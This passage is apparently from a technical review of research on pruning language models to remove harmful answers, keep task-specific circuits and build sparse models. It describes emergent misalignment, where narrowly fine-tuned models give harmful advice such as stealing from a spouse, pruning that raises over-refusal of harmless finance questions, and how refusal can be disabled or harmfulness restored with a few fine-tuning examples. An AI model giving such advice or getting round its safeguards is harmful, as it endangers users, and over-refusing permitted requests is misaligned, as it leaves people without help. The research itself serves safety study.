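Orgad and colleagues tested whether each kind of harm depends on its own weights, in which case practitioners would need examples of every kind. They pruned weights selected with examples from one category and measured the effect on another, after removing every request that involved both. When they selected weights with malware and tested on privacy violations, for example, they removed requests for malware that steals personal data. Pruning for one category substantially reduced harmful answers in nearly all the others, even with refusal disabled. Pruning for malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm.

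The weights selected for two kinds of harm also overlapped far more with each other than with the weights selected for answering trivia questions. This suggests that pruning might work on harmful requests that nobody anticipated, although all the categories tested were ones that safety training usually covers.

These weights seem to be spread across many layers. Orgad and colleagues repeated the pruning within limited ranges of layers to find the smallest range that reproduced the full effect. For refusal, five to seven consecutive layers were enough in models with 32 to 64 layers. For harmful answers, half the layers were needed in Llama, and no range covering half the layers was enough in the Qwen models. They conclude that pruning does not remove a single localised step in the model's computation. They did not work out what the individual weights do, so it remains unclear how the model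 composes a harmful answer.

### What else the cut changes

Most benchmark scores fell only slightly. Llama's accuracy fell from 68% to 64% on trivia questions, and its average accuracy on a set of reasoning and language tests fell from 63% to 58%. Qwen-14B lost about four points on each. Instruction following declined most, partly because the pruned models refused more often. Some of the removed weights had apparently suppressed refusal.

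Standard benchmarks contain few questions close to the topics a model has learned to refuse, so they can miss damage that pruning does there. Orgad and colleagues therefore wrote a set of harmless questions about personal finance, where safety training also teaches models to refuse some requests, such as those about insider trading. Pruning raised Llama's refusal rate on these questions from 2.3% to 70.1%. The pruned Qwen-14B still answered nearly all of them but began with an apology 73% of the time, although it had never apologised before pruning.

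The pruned models could still recognise harm, but not as well as before. When asked whether a harmful request was harmful, or why, they often refused to respond. Qwen-14B refused 99% of requests for an explanation, up from 1%. Supplying the first few words of an answer avoided these refusals, and the explanations were still reasonable. A language model rated them 3.9 out of 5 for Qwen, down from 5.0, and 4.2 for Llama, down from 4.6. Both models still identified at least 90% of harmful requests, but the share of harmless requests that Llama wrongly called harmful rose from 2% to 32%.

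Orgad and colleagues describe these abilities as largely preserved, which is fair for Qwen but generous for Llama. Still, these abilities declined far less than the generation of harmful answers did. They also selected separate sets of weights for generating harmful answers, refusing, explaining harm and detecting it, and any two sets shared at most about 3% of their combined weights. These results suggest that a model could identify dangerous material without being able to write it, which would be useful for moderating content.

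### Why some abilities separate and others don't

Orgad and colleagues tested whether B-TAP could isolate any ability by using it to remove factual knowledge, with answers to 1,000 trivia questions as the target set. As trivia accuracy fell, the ability to give harmful answers fell roughly in proportion. They take this as evidence that how well an ability can be separated from others depends on the ability and not just on the method.

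The comparison isn't quite symmetrical, though, because a useful answer about malware requires factual knowledge, whereas naming a capital city doesn't require any willingness to cause harm. Removing facts should therefore reduce harmful answers even if the two abilities had partly separate weights. The experiment shows that B-TAP can't remove factual knowledge in general while leaving everything else intact, but it doesn't show whether B-TAP could remove a narrow body of facts.

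Safety training may make it easier to remove harmful answers without damaging a model's other abilities. With the loss of trivia accuracy limited to five points, pruning reduced harmfulness by 47.5% in Llama-3.1-8B before any instruction training and by 92.2% in the instruction-trained version. Pruning worked nearly as well on the untuned Qwen models as on the tuned ones, but the untuned models already refused 40% to 48% of harmful requests, so their training data probably included some examples of refusal.

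OLMo-3-7B's developers released a version from each stage of training, so the effects of pruning can be compared across stages. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good answers, made pruning more effective only while refusal was working. The next stage was preference training, in which the model learns to favour the better of two answers. After this stage, the reduction from pruning with refusal disabled rose from 38.5% to 94.1%. Orgad and colleagues suggest that safety training first teaches a model to refuse and later concentrates the ability to answer harmfully in fewer, more separate weights.

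This would be a surprising benefit of training that users can easily bypass, but the evidence comes from released models, not a controlled experiment. Preference training also came later in OLMo's development and used different data, so its objective may not be the cause. Separability also depended on model size in the Qwen family. Harmful answers were inseparable in the model with 1.5 billion weights, separable with significant side effects in the one with 7 billion, and most separable in those with 14 and 32 billion. Nobody has shown whether this trend continues in much larger models.

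### Relearning harmful answers

The pruned models regained much of their harmfulness score after fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples. So few examples could not have taught the models the contents of answers about malware, fraud and physical harm, so pruning must have left most of that knowledge in the models.

The scores also made the recovery look more complete than it was. Asked to continue a plan for a tool that writes fake reviews, for example, the original Llama gave a detailed specification, while the pruned and fine-tuned Llama gave only a name and one sentence of description. StrongREJECT still scored the first answer 0.95 and the second 0.81. Orgad and colleagues therefore had another language model rate, from 1 to 10, how useful each answer would be to someone with bad intentions. The median for the original models was 9, and many more of the pruned models' answers scored between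 1 and 4. Pruning made the behaviour harder to restore fully, but someone with the weights and a few examples could still recover a good deal of it.

Even harmless fine-tuning weakened the protection. Training on general instructions is known to make safety-trained models more compliant with harmful requests. After this training, Llama scored 0.300 without pruning and 0.036 with it. Qwen-32B scored 0.224 without pruning and 0.153 with it, so pruning reduced the harm by only about a third.

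### Pruning before a model is fine-tuned

Orgad and colleagues also applied B-TAP to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad advice makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Their three training sets contained bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up extreme sports. When a user said she was fed up with her husband, a model trained on the medical examples suggested stealing from him to gain leverage.

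The aim here was to prevent a behaviour the original model didn't yet have. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on 5,000 examples of bad medical advice and had it respond to another 1,000 prompts. They used those responses to score the weights of the original model, pruned it, and then fine-tuned the pruned model on the same 5,000 examples. The pruned model learned to give bad medical advice just as well as an unpruned one, but was much less likely to misbehave on other subjects. For example, it suggested couples therapy for the unhappy marriage.

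The effect appeared in all three models and for all three kinds of advice. Pruning weights selected using one kind often also helped when the later fine-tuning used another. Pruning random weights did not help. Pruning occasionally had side effects, such as a significant drop in Qwen-14B's coding scores when the weights were selected using the extreme-sports examples. This experiment is a weaker example of removal without retraining than the main one, because finding the weights requires training a misaligned copy. The method could still be useful to a developer who expects customers to fine-tune a model on data of unknown quality.

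An earlier version of the work, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, made the stronger claim that harmful answers depend on one compact set of weights. It argued that this explained emergent misalignment, since fine-tuning that engaged those weights in one domain could affect all domains. In the later version, pruning weights to remove harmful answers reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and by much less than pruning to remove it directly. Orgad and colleagues now treat harmful answers and emergent misalignment as separate problems, each with its own set of shared weights.

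They claim only that the selected weights are necessary for the behaviour, not sufficient. They present the results as "insight rather than a deployable defense". The remaining problems they list include damage to neighbouring topics and the need for tests on larger models.

### Pruning without gradients

Si and colleagues wanted a method that someone with a single graphics card could use. They started from the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains much smaller subnetworks that can do the same task. By analogy, they proposed that a safety-trained model contains "unsafe tickets", subnetworks left over from its original training that produce harmful answers in some situations.

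Their examples also come from the model itself. They give it a range of harmful prompts, limit each response to 50 tokens, and use an automatic classifier and a list of refusal phrases to sort the responses into safe and unsafe. From each group they select 32 varied examples. They then score weights by adapting Wanda, a method for compressing models. For a weight $w$,

$$S = |w| \cdot a, \qquad I = \frac{S_{\text{unsafe}}}{S_{\text{safe}} + \epsilon},$$

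where $a$ measures the strength of the activations that reach the weight while the model writes its response, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. Suppose $w$ is 0.5 and $a$ is 6 for unsafe responses and 2 for safe ones. The two values of $S$ are 3 and 1, so the ratio is 3.

A weight of 0.01 with the same input would give 0.06 and 0.02, which is again a ratio of 3. The size of the weight cancels out, so all the weights that take input from the same neuron get practically the same score. The method is described as pruning individual weights, but its formula in effect ranks neurons, much as selective pruning does. Like the bias score in *Fairness Pruning*, this score has no sign, so a neuron that makes harmful answers less likely could rank as high as one that helps produce them.

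The method partly makes up for this by searching. It ranks the model's weight matrices by the total score of the top 10% of weights in each, and the greedy version removes those weights from the highest-ranked matrix, then repeats the process. The other version uses beam search, which keeps several candidates instead of committing to one. It starts with five pruned models, tries up to five further cuts on each, and keeps the best five of the results. The best are meant to be those with a low loss on safe responses and a high loss on unsafe ones. (The published formula has the subtraction the wrong way round for this, presumably by mistake.)

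The search ended once it had removed at least 3% of the weights. Si and colleagues then chose the final model by its safety and usefulness on separate data. All the removed weights were in the two types of matrix through which attention heads and MLPs write to the residual stream.

The experiments tested Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 most thoroughly. They measured over-refusal on harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones, and usefulness by having a language model rate ordinary answers from 1 to 10.

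| Version | Unsafe answers (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.8 | 22.7 | 8.07 |
| Preference training | 17.0 | 23.7 | 7.95 |
| Long safety prompt | 0.00 | 59.7 | 7.33 |
| Pruned in one pass | 11.2 | 36.3 | 2.70 |
| Greedy search | 1.67 | 46.0 | 6.96 |
| Beam search | 1.17 | 46.0 | 7.13 |

Removing 3% of the weights evenly across the model ruined it and left half of the unsafe answers. A search using the same kind of score reduced unsafe answers by about 95%. In the version published at the ACL conference in July 2026, Si and colleagues show that this improvement is much too large to be chance. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of unsafe answers was 18.0% to 27.8% before pruning and 0.33% to 2.33% after beam search. The greedy search took less than eight minutes and 18 gigabytes of memory, and the beam search took 41 minutes.

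But the model refused nearly half of the harmless prompts, twice as many as before, and its usefulness score fell by almost a point. Two larger Mistral models had a milder trade-off. In the largest, unsafe answers fell from 15.8% to 3.83%, over-refusal rose from 16.3% to 24.3%, and usefulness fell from 8.90 to 8.06. Four kinds of automated attack succeeded about half the time against the original Mistral-7B, and between 0.67% and 21.8% of the time after pruning.

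### Lost ability or more refusal?

Pruning three percent of Mistral-7B removes more than 200 million weights, thousands of times more than B-TAP removes from a model of similar size. The two methods' scores are not directly comparable, because one group averaged a harmfulness rating and the other counted unsafe answers. Still, a method that uses the direction of each weight's effect seems to need to remove far fewer weights than one that uses only how active the weight's input is.

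The more important difference is that Si and colleagues never tested their pruned models with refusal disabled. Several of their results suggest that pruning mainly made Mistral refuse more often. Its refusal rate on the harmful test prompts rose from 55.7% to 93.2%. This 37.5-point increase is more than enough to account for the 21.6-point drop in unsafe answers. The pruned model also assigned a much lower probability than before to the first word of an unsafe answer, and a higher probability to typical refusal phrases.

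This is harder to judge because of how unsafe answers were counted. An answer never counted as unsafe if it contained any phrase from a refusal list, which includes "illegal", "unethical" and "As an AI". An answer that warned the user that something was illegal and then explained how to do it would therefore not count as unsafe.

B-TAP's results on Mistral show a similar pattern. Within the ten-point limit, it reduced harmfulness by up to 90.4% with refusal working, but by at most 39.7% with refusal disabled. With refusal disabled and a five-point limit, the largest reduction was 12.2%. Orgad and colleagues attribute this to Mistral's lack of explicit safety training. However, they tested version 0.3 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, whereas Si and colleagues tested version 0.2, so the result may not apply exactly to both versions.

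Some evidence suggests that refusal isn't the whole explanation. The pruned Mistral gave a lower probability not only to the first word of an answer but also to some dangerous terms later in it. In a version of Llama 3 whose safety training had been weakened by later fine-tuning, over-refusal fell from 43.0% to 24.3% while unsafe answers fell from 20.2% to 3.67%. Pruning up to 200 million weights could also easily damage the ability to write harmful answers, since it made ordinary answers less useful.

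It seems likely that in Mistral-7B the method of Si and colleagues mostly increases refusal and removes some ability as a side effect, but this is an inference from separate experiments on two versions of the model. A direct test would be to disable refusal in the pruned version 0.2 and repeat the harmful requests. The answer matters most for models with public weights, because an attacker can disable refusal in them too. Orgad and colleagues found that cuts within five to seven layers were enough to do this.

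## Experiments that keep only the parts a task needs

Specialisation starts from examples of the task a model should still perform and removes whatever contributes little to it, whereas most of the pruning experiments so far started from examples of something to remove. A developer who wants a coding assistant needs examples of coding, but none of flattery, hate speech or advice on poisons. The approach could therefore remove behaviours that nobody thought to list, which is the main safety argument for narrow models. But it also makes the model less general, and may remove anything missing from the examples, including useful habits such as refusing harmful requests.

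Keeping only the parts a chosen task needs removes another ability only if that ability depends on parts the task doesn't use. Writing malware and writing ordinary software probably use mostly the same parts, so a model cut down to coding could well keep both. Most of the experiments measured little besides performance on the chosen task, which doesn't show whether other abilities remain.

*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) shows that training a narrow model from the start can fail. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks to determine whether a string of ones and zeros had an odd or even number of ones in certain positions. Four simple subtasks used four positions each, and a composite subtask used all sixteen. Of 40 networks whose training data included the simple subtasks, 27 learned the composite one, while none of 40 trained on the composite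 subtask alone learned it, even after two billion examples. Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and point out that many narrow systems learn well from narrow data. But where a skill builds on simpler ones, developers may have to train a broad model first and then prune it.

### Extracting a circuit as a smaller model

In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo turned circuits in GPT-2 small into separate models. Their algorithm starts at the last layer and works back to the first, testing one attention head at a time. It applies mean ablation to the head, using a sample of the task's sentences, then measures how far the predictions have moved from the original model's. The measure is the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities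 agree and grows as they differ. Let $f$ be the original model, $g$ the model as pruned so far, and $g'$ the same model with this head also ablated. The algorithm deletes the head for good if

$$\mathrm{KL}(f \,\|\, g') - \mathrm{KL}(f \,\|\, g) < \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is a threshold that the user sets. If the divergence rises from 0.020 to 0.023 and $\alpha$ is 0.01, the head goes. The user can choose to test the MLPs in the same way. Each test runs on the model as already pruned, so it takes earlier deletions into account, which a single round of attribution scores can't do.

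For each deleted head, the extracted model keeps only the head's average output, a fixed vector that it adds to the residual stream. This vector takes up very little space, so the file shrinks. The extracted model needs no further training.

The researchers chose three tasks with known circuits. The first was the name task that Wang and colleagues studied. The second was to supply the third letter of an acronym, such as the "O" in "CEO". The third used a sentence about a war that began in 1732, which the model had to complete with a later year. The table shows averages over five runs.

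| Task | Parts tested for removal | Reduction in weights (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acronyms | Heads | 32.9 | 99.9 |
| Acronyms | Heads and MLPs | 63.7 | 78.6 |
| Names | Heads | 28.7 | 100.0 |
| Names | Heads and MLPs | 72.3 | 96.5 |
| Years | Heads | 32.7 | 100.0 |
| Years | Heads and MLPs | 82.8 | 99.8 |

These reductions are calculated without counting the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back. With the tables included, the largest reduction is about 57% of GPT-2 small's 124 million weights. Two thirds of the weights outside the tables are in the MLPs, so removing only attention heads can cut those weights by a third at most. One acronym model came close to that limit, keeping only two of its 144 heads.

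The extracted models also run faster because they skip the deleted parts' calculations. Ordinary circuit-finding tools tend to slow a model down because they leave all the parts in place and intercept their outputs.

For comparison, García-Carrasco and colleagues trained small networks from scratch to imitate GPT-2's outputs, a technique called distillation. These networks reached at most 13% accuracy on acronyms and 3% on names, but 93% on years. The test gives extraction an advantage, because most distillation needs far more than a few hundred examples.

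The extracted models contained only 20% to 57% of the heads that earlier researchers had identified by hand for the same tasks. Some of the missing heads had contributed little. Others could be missing because their output varied so little across the task's sentences that a fixed average could replace it. But these averages still carry information specific to the task, such as that a name should come next, so they would be wrong for most other text.

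Keeping only the parts a task needs probably destroys many of GPT-2's other abilities, but the researchers tested the extracted models only on the chosen tasks. Those tasks were very narrow, with prompts of a fixed length and a single token to predict.

### When a circuit still needs the rest of the model

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, searched for circuits in CodeLlama-13B, a model more than 100 times larger than GPT-2 small. Like *Circuit Breaking*, their method learns a mask over connections and leaves the weights frozen. But a cut connection carries the sending component's output from a run of the full model on a corrupted prompt, instead of zero or an average. Each corrupted prompt is the original with a small change that alters the right answer. The optimiser cuts as many connections as possible while keeping the circuit's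 output close to the full model's. On a varied version of the name task in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits were as faithful as those from the next-best method, with 2.65 times fewer connections.

CodeLlama's task was to decide whether a logical expression, such as "(not False) and True", is true or false. The prompt contained either instructions or three worked examples, and the researchers found a separate circuit for each format.

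| Version | Connections | Accuracy with instructions (%) | Accuracy with worked examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00 | 89.25 |
| Circuit for instructions | 1,041 | 79.25 | 74.50 |
| Circuit for worked examples | 1,464 | 75.75 | 87.25 |

Each circuit leaves out more than 99.96% of the connections and loses less than three points of accuracy in its own format. In the other format, the circuits lose 6 and 15 points, although the task is the same. The circuit for instructions gave the same answer as the full model only 90% of the time, despite its similar accuracy.

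This result does not show that CodeLlama needs only 0.04% of its connections for logic, because the cut connections still deliver activations from the full model's run on the corrupted prompt. That prompt is nearly identical to the real one, so these activations already reflect the layout of the question, the kind of answer required and most of the expression. The circuit only has to supply the effect of the small difference between the prompts. Using the circuit takes more computation than using the full model alone, because the full model has to run as well. No part of the model has been removed, so no unwanted ability has been removed either.

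Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, show how much a circuit can depend on this support. Their software library, CircuitKIT, finds circuits, tests them and uses them to modify models. One of its tests fills in the rest of the model with activations from corrupted prompts, as Bhaskar and colleagues did. Another sets the rest to zero. Both use the score

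$$F = \frac{y_{\text{circuit}} - y_{\text{corrupt}}}{y_{\text{clean}} - y_{\text{corrupt}}},$$

where $y$ measures how strongly the model favours the right answer over the wrong one. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than the full model on a corrupted prompt.

For the name task, circuits from six models scored between 0.91 and 1.00 when corrupted activations replaced the removed parts. When zeros replaced those parts, the scores ranged from 0.24 to 1.00, even though each circuit kept about 70% of the model's heads and MLPs.

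A circuit for refusal in Qwen2.5-1.5B did far worse. It scored 0.85 with corrupted activations and −2.61 with zeros. By itself, it leaned further towards "yes" on harmful requests than the full model did on harmless ones, so a developer who kept only this circuit to preserve refusal would have got a model that leaned towards complying with harmful requests.

Some of this damage may come from replacing the removed parts with zeros. García-Carrasco and colleagues could remove only about 20% of GPT-2 small this way before accuracy collapsed, and had to use averages instead of zeros to remove more.

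### Circuit scores against simpler criteria

CircuitKIT's pruning function sets the lowest-scoring heads and MLP components to zero. The model stays the same size until a separate export step deletes those parts and writes an ordinary model file. Seth and colleagues used several scoring methods to remove 30% of the heads and MLP blocks from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, then tested it on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. CircuitKIT can train a small adapter to repair a pruned model, but this comparison did not use any training after pruning.

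Magnitude pruning removes the parts with the smallest weights. The Taylor criterion is a loss-gradient estimate, like the attribution score in the sycophancy experiment. The other main group is circuit-finding methods. IBCircuit learns a mask, while EAP multiplies a gradient by the change in a component's activation between a normal and a corrupted prompt. EAP-IG and EAP-GP are versions of EAP that combine gradients from several points between the two prompts. CD-T tracks each component's contribution to the prediction and uses no gradients.

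| Criterion | Accuracy kept (% of original) | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned model | 100 | 11 |
| Taylor | 102.7 | 94 |
| IBCircuit | 98.6 | 156 |
| EAP-GP | 92.7 | 56 |
| EAP | 86.6 | 90 |
| EAP-IG | 57.1 | 36 |
| Random | 51.9 | 340,000 |
| CD-T | 50.2 | 1,407 |
| Magnitude | 50.1 | 3,335 |

The unpruned model answered 75.5% of the questions correctly, so keeping 50.1% of that accuracy means answering about 38% correctly. EAP-IG's 57.1% comes to 43%. Both are below the 50% expected from guessing. Magnitude therefore failed completely, and the loss gradient did slightly better than the best circuit method.

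The circuit methods ranged from excellent to useless, and the usual test of a circuit, which uses corrupted activations, did not predict which would work. Across ten criteria, those whose circuits scored higher on this test tended to prune worse, with a correlation of −0.78. This result comes from one run on one model and one task, and Seth and colleagues found that the relationship changes direction on other tasks. A practitioner would therefore have to prune the model and test it to find out whether a method works.

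After Taylor pruning, the model answered the questions as well as before, but its perplexity on Wikipedia text was more than eight times higher. Answering yes or no requires little command of English, so a benchmark of this kind can miss severe damage. Perplexity is the only measure here of what else the model lost, and it doesn't show which abilities are gone.

### Whether a skill has its own neurons

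Michaud and colleagues tested whether cutting a network down to one skill removes another. They trained small networks on two separate families of the odd-or-even subtasks, then pruned them to keep the composite skill from one family, scoring neurons only by their effect on that skill. Accuracy on the skill fell quickly during pruning, but 1,000 steps of further training restored it. That was too few steps to learn the skill from scratch, so much of the mechanism must have survived.

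They could often recover part of the unwanted composite skill too, even when they pruned as far as they could while still recovering 98% accuracy on the wanted one. In some networks, the unwanted skill was permanently lost. The outcome depended heavily on the random numbers each network started from, which a developer has no way of choosing for this purpose.

They got a more reliable result by training the network on the wanted skill with an added penalty,

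$$R(\theta) = \sum_{g} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2},$$

where each group $g$ contains the weights of one neuron. The penalty adds up the lengths of these groups, which pushes entire neurons towards zero. After 10,000 steps, Michaud and colleagues could prune more neurons without harming the wanted skill, and could not recover the unwanted one at any level of pruning. This works, but it counts as retraining.

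They then pruned Llama-3.2-1B for predicting Python code. Pruning alone raised the loss quickly, so they trained the pruned model on Python. For the same amount of training data and the same model size, pruning followed by training worked much better than training a new model or distilling one from Llama-3.1-8B. Pruning also worked better than distillation in small networks that recognised handwritten even digits.

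However, removing random parts of Llama worked about as well as pruning by attribution score once the model had trained on Python again. In one comparison, Michaud and colleagues removed half of the neurons and a fifth of the residual stream's dimensions. By the time the model pruned by attribution score had returned to the original loss of about 1.3, the randomly pruned model was at 1.301. They see no sign of a separate set of Python neurons, at least not one they could identify with their scores.

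This seems to conflict with the results of Pochinkov and Schoots, who removed coding ability faster than other abilities by pruning neurons. But they did no further training, and Michaud and colleagues' attribution scores also beat random choice until further training removed the difference. The correlation between those scores and the measured effect of removal, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for dimensions of the residual stream, so choosing dimensions by score is not very different from choosing them at random.

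Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the Python models and the digit networks only on the chosen task. These experiments clearly show that pruning is efficient, but it is unknown whether the Llama models lost any other abilities.

### Dropping experts for one domain

Mixture-of-experts models have a more natural unit to remove. Deleting an expert makes the file smaller, and the router simply chooses among the experts that remain. Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, did this with DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights and 256 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer. For each domain, they took 25 example questions with the model's own answers and gave every expert the score

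$$I = \sum_t g_t\, \lVert e_t \rVert\, \big(1 - \cos(h_t, \tilde h_t)\big).$$

Here $g_t$ is the weight that the router gives the expert on token $t$, $e_t$ is the expert's output, and $h_t$ and $\tilde h_t$ are the residual stream before and after the experts write to it. An expert scores highly if the router gives it a large weight, its output is large, and the experts together change the stream substantially. The scoring uses no gradients, and the model is not trained afterwards.

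Keeping the best 128 experts per layer for each domain lowered the average over eight benchmarks only from 67.2 to 66.6, whereas keeping 128 random experts lowered it to 17.4. With 64 experts, the score on one mathematics competition fell from 77.1 to 72.8, but the score on a medical exam fell from 92.7 to 26.6.

Dong and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, removing only the experts that ranked in the top 128 for one domain but not for either of the other two. The table shows the change in each score, in percentage points.

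| Experts removed | Mathematics | Science | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −9.75 | −1.72 | +1.95 |
| Science | +2.25 | −11.82 | −2.25 |
| Coding | +1.59 | +0.81 | −6.64 |

The cuts were selective, but the model without its mathematics experts still scored 67.3 in the competition, so most of its mathematical ability must depend on experts that other domains also use. If knowledge of virology is stored in the same way, removing the virology experts would make the model only somewhat worse at virology.

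Experts may also be too coarse a unit. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) traces specialisation to individual neurons within and across experts. In six models, keeping half of the neurons preserved 61% to 88% of performance with one version of the method, and keeping three quarters preserved 91% to 98%. The same neurons had to serve all the domains, so the test shows how far a general model can shrink but not how far it can be narrowed to one domain.

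*Half the Experts, All the Code* (Jha, 2026) examines both wanted and unwanted abilities in newer models. Jha used about 2,000 samples, 70% of them related to coding, to choose which experts to keep, and deleted the others without retraining. The table shows the results for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with the percentage of problems solved on two sets of Python exercises.

| Experts kept | HumanEval+ (%) | MBPP+ (%) | Perplexity on code | Perplexity on general chat |
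|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89.0 | 77.2 | 5.38 | 5.20 |
| 75% | 89.0 | 75.9 | 5.42 | 5.80 |
| 50% | 89.6 | 72.8 | 5.49 | 12.00 |
| 25% | 78.7 | 65.9 | 5.45 | 30.92 |

With half the experts removed, the model did as well as before on one set of exercises and lost 4.4 points on the other, while its perplexity on general chat more than doubled. After deeper cuts, light fine-tuning recovered about half of the lost performance. The best method for selecting experts differed between models. The method that worked best on Qwen scored 12.8 points lower than another on Gemma 4.

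Jha also tried ranking experts by how much more they mattered for coding than for general text, a ratio similar to the one selective pruning uses to choose which neurons to remove. Giving the ratio more weight made results worse, because coding also needs experts that are important for everything. A ratio like this can identify parts that are safe to remove, but a model can't code if it keeps only the parts most specific to coding.

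The rise in chat perplexity shows that the damage was mostly outside coding, but it doesn't show that the model lost any particular ability. Jha found one pruned model that had better perplexity than the original but solved 58 percentage points fewer coding problems. It is just as possible that a model that has become poor at predicting ordinary chat can still answer a question about nerve agents. A developer would have to test the model on such questions, then retest it after a little further training, as Michaud and colleagues did with their toy networks.

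## Models built or rewritten so that behaviours can be separated

The methods described so far start with ordinarily trained networks, in which most parts serve several purposes. Training affects how easily behaviours can be separated. Orgad and colleagues found that harmful answers became easier to remove from OLMo-3-7B after preference training, although the training wasn't designed for that. Some researchers now try to separate behaviours deliberately, by training models whose parts have few connections, describing an existing model in different units, or deciding before training where a behaviour will be stored. This can make pruning simpler, but it usually requires a lot of training first.

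### Keeping most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-2-style models on Python code while holding most of the weights at zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). A zero weight is a missing connection, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream. This makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

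After every training step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. If four weights are 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.7 and the limit is two, it keeps only 0.9 and −0.7. Training still computes gradients for the other two, so a later update may make them large enough to keep. Training begins with a dense network and gradually lowers the share of non-zero weights, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

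Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they learned a mask over small units, such as single neurons and channels of an attention head. They optimised the mask to switch off as many units as possible while keeping the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They fixed each switched-off unit at its average value over the training data.

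The resulting circuits had about 16 times fewer connections than those from a dense model that predicted code equally well. When the researchers removed only a circuit's units, the model did far worse on the task.

The circuit for closing strings has nine connections, few enough to describe completely. One neuron in the first layer responds to any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction.

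This is promising for pruning because each of those connections is a single non-zero weight in the file, unlike the virtual weights between components in an ordinary transformer. But the two neurons and two attention channels in this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only nine, so deleting the components would also affect whatever uses the other 32. Only some of the units had the same meaning across all the training data.

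Other circuits were more entangled. A circuit that counts nested brackets uses six channels with 283 connections to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues left further attention channels and neurons out of their description, and these add another 1,217 connections. They interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

### What sparsity costs

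At a fixed total size, a model with more zero weights has smaller circuits but predicts text less well. Making the network wider while keeping the same number of non-zero weights makes circuits smaller and predictions better, because there are more possible connections to choose from during training. However, the full weight matrices grow, and so does the computation. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than dense models of similar ability.

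They haven't managed to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Part of the engineering difficulty is that scattered zeros don't easily reduce computation, particularly during training, which still needs gradients for the zero weights. Many neurons also become permanently inactive, which wastes capacity.

In the more complex tasks, weight-sparse models still spread concepts over several units that also do other work. Gao and colleagues suggest that much wider models might fix this, but also that a little superposition may be useful to a network. Even if every unit had one clear meaning, a complex behaviour in a capable model could need an enormous circuit. The researchers do not expect weight-sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones, so they consider it infeasible to build frontier models this way. *The difference between activation sparsity,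 circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a later post about the same work, describes having to train a new model as a drawback that the researchers accept in return for clean circuits.

One possible way around this drawback is to train a sparse model as a companion to an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues trained such a pair with "bridges", small learned maps that translate activations between the two models at each layer. They changed the channel in the sparse model that records the type of quotation mark, and translated the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The same procedure worked less well on a second task.

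Both models had only four layers, and the change was a form of steering. The approach still requires training a sparse model, though Gao and colleagues suggest that a companion model trained only on a narrow subject, such as refusal or deception, would take less compute.

### Whether the circuits belong to the model

A small, readable circuit helps with removal only if the full model uses it. Drori (2026) tested this in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* by training two-layer models on simple stories. The sparse models had between 0.5 and 1.3 million non-zero weights. He largely reproduced the main result, that sparse models have smaller circuits than a dense one. This held on two tasks about pronouns. On a third task, predicting whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin.

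He then tested the pruning method on a nonsensical task. After a sentence such as "when rita went to the woods", the circuit had to predict "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. No model would have learned this from stories, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 units that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible task, predicting "she" or "he", needed about ten units. The difference in size is somewhat reassuring, but finding a circuit for a behaviour doesn't prove that the model has that behaviour.

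The circuits for real tasks also worked differently from the models they came from. In one full model, an attention head attended strongly to the name to choose the pronoun. In the pruned version, the same head attended equally to every word, and the circuit got the right answer by keeping only channels that respond to names. Pruning also changed what some units represented. One was positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the pruned one.

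In his most telling test, Drori checked how pruned circuits handled new kinds of input. The prompts resembled "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", and the correct next word was "him" or "her", matching the first name. He pruned using only prompts in which the two names had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The full model was right on 89% of these prompts and 81% of those where both names had the same gender, so it must mostly have been using the first name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting points and kept the 77 runs that reached the target loss. Many of these circuits were almost always wrong on same-gender prompts, which means they had relied on the second name.

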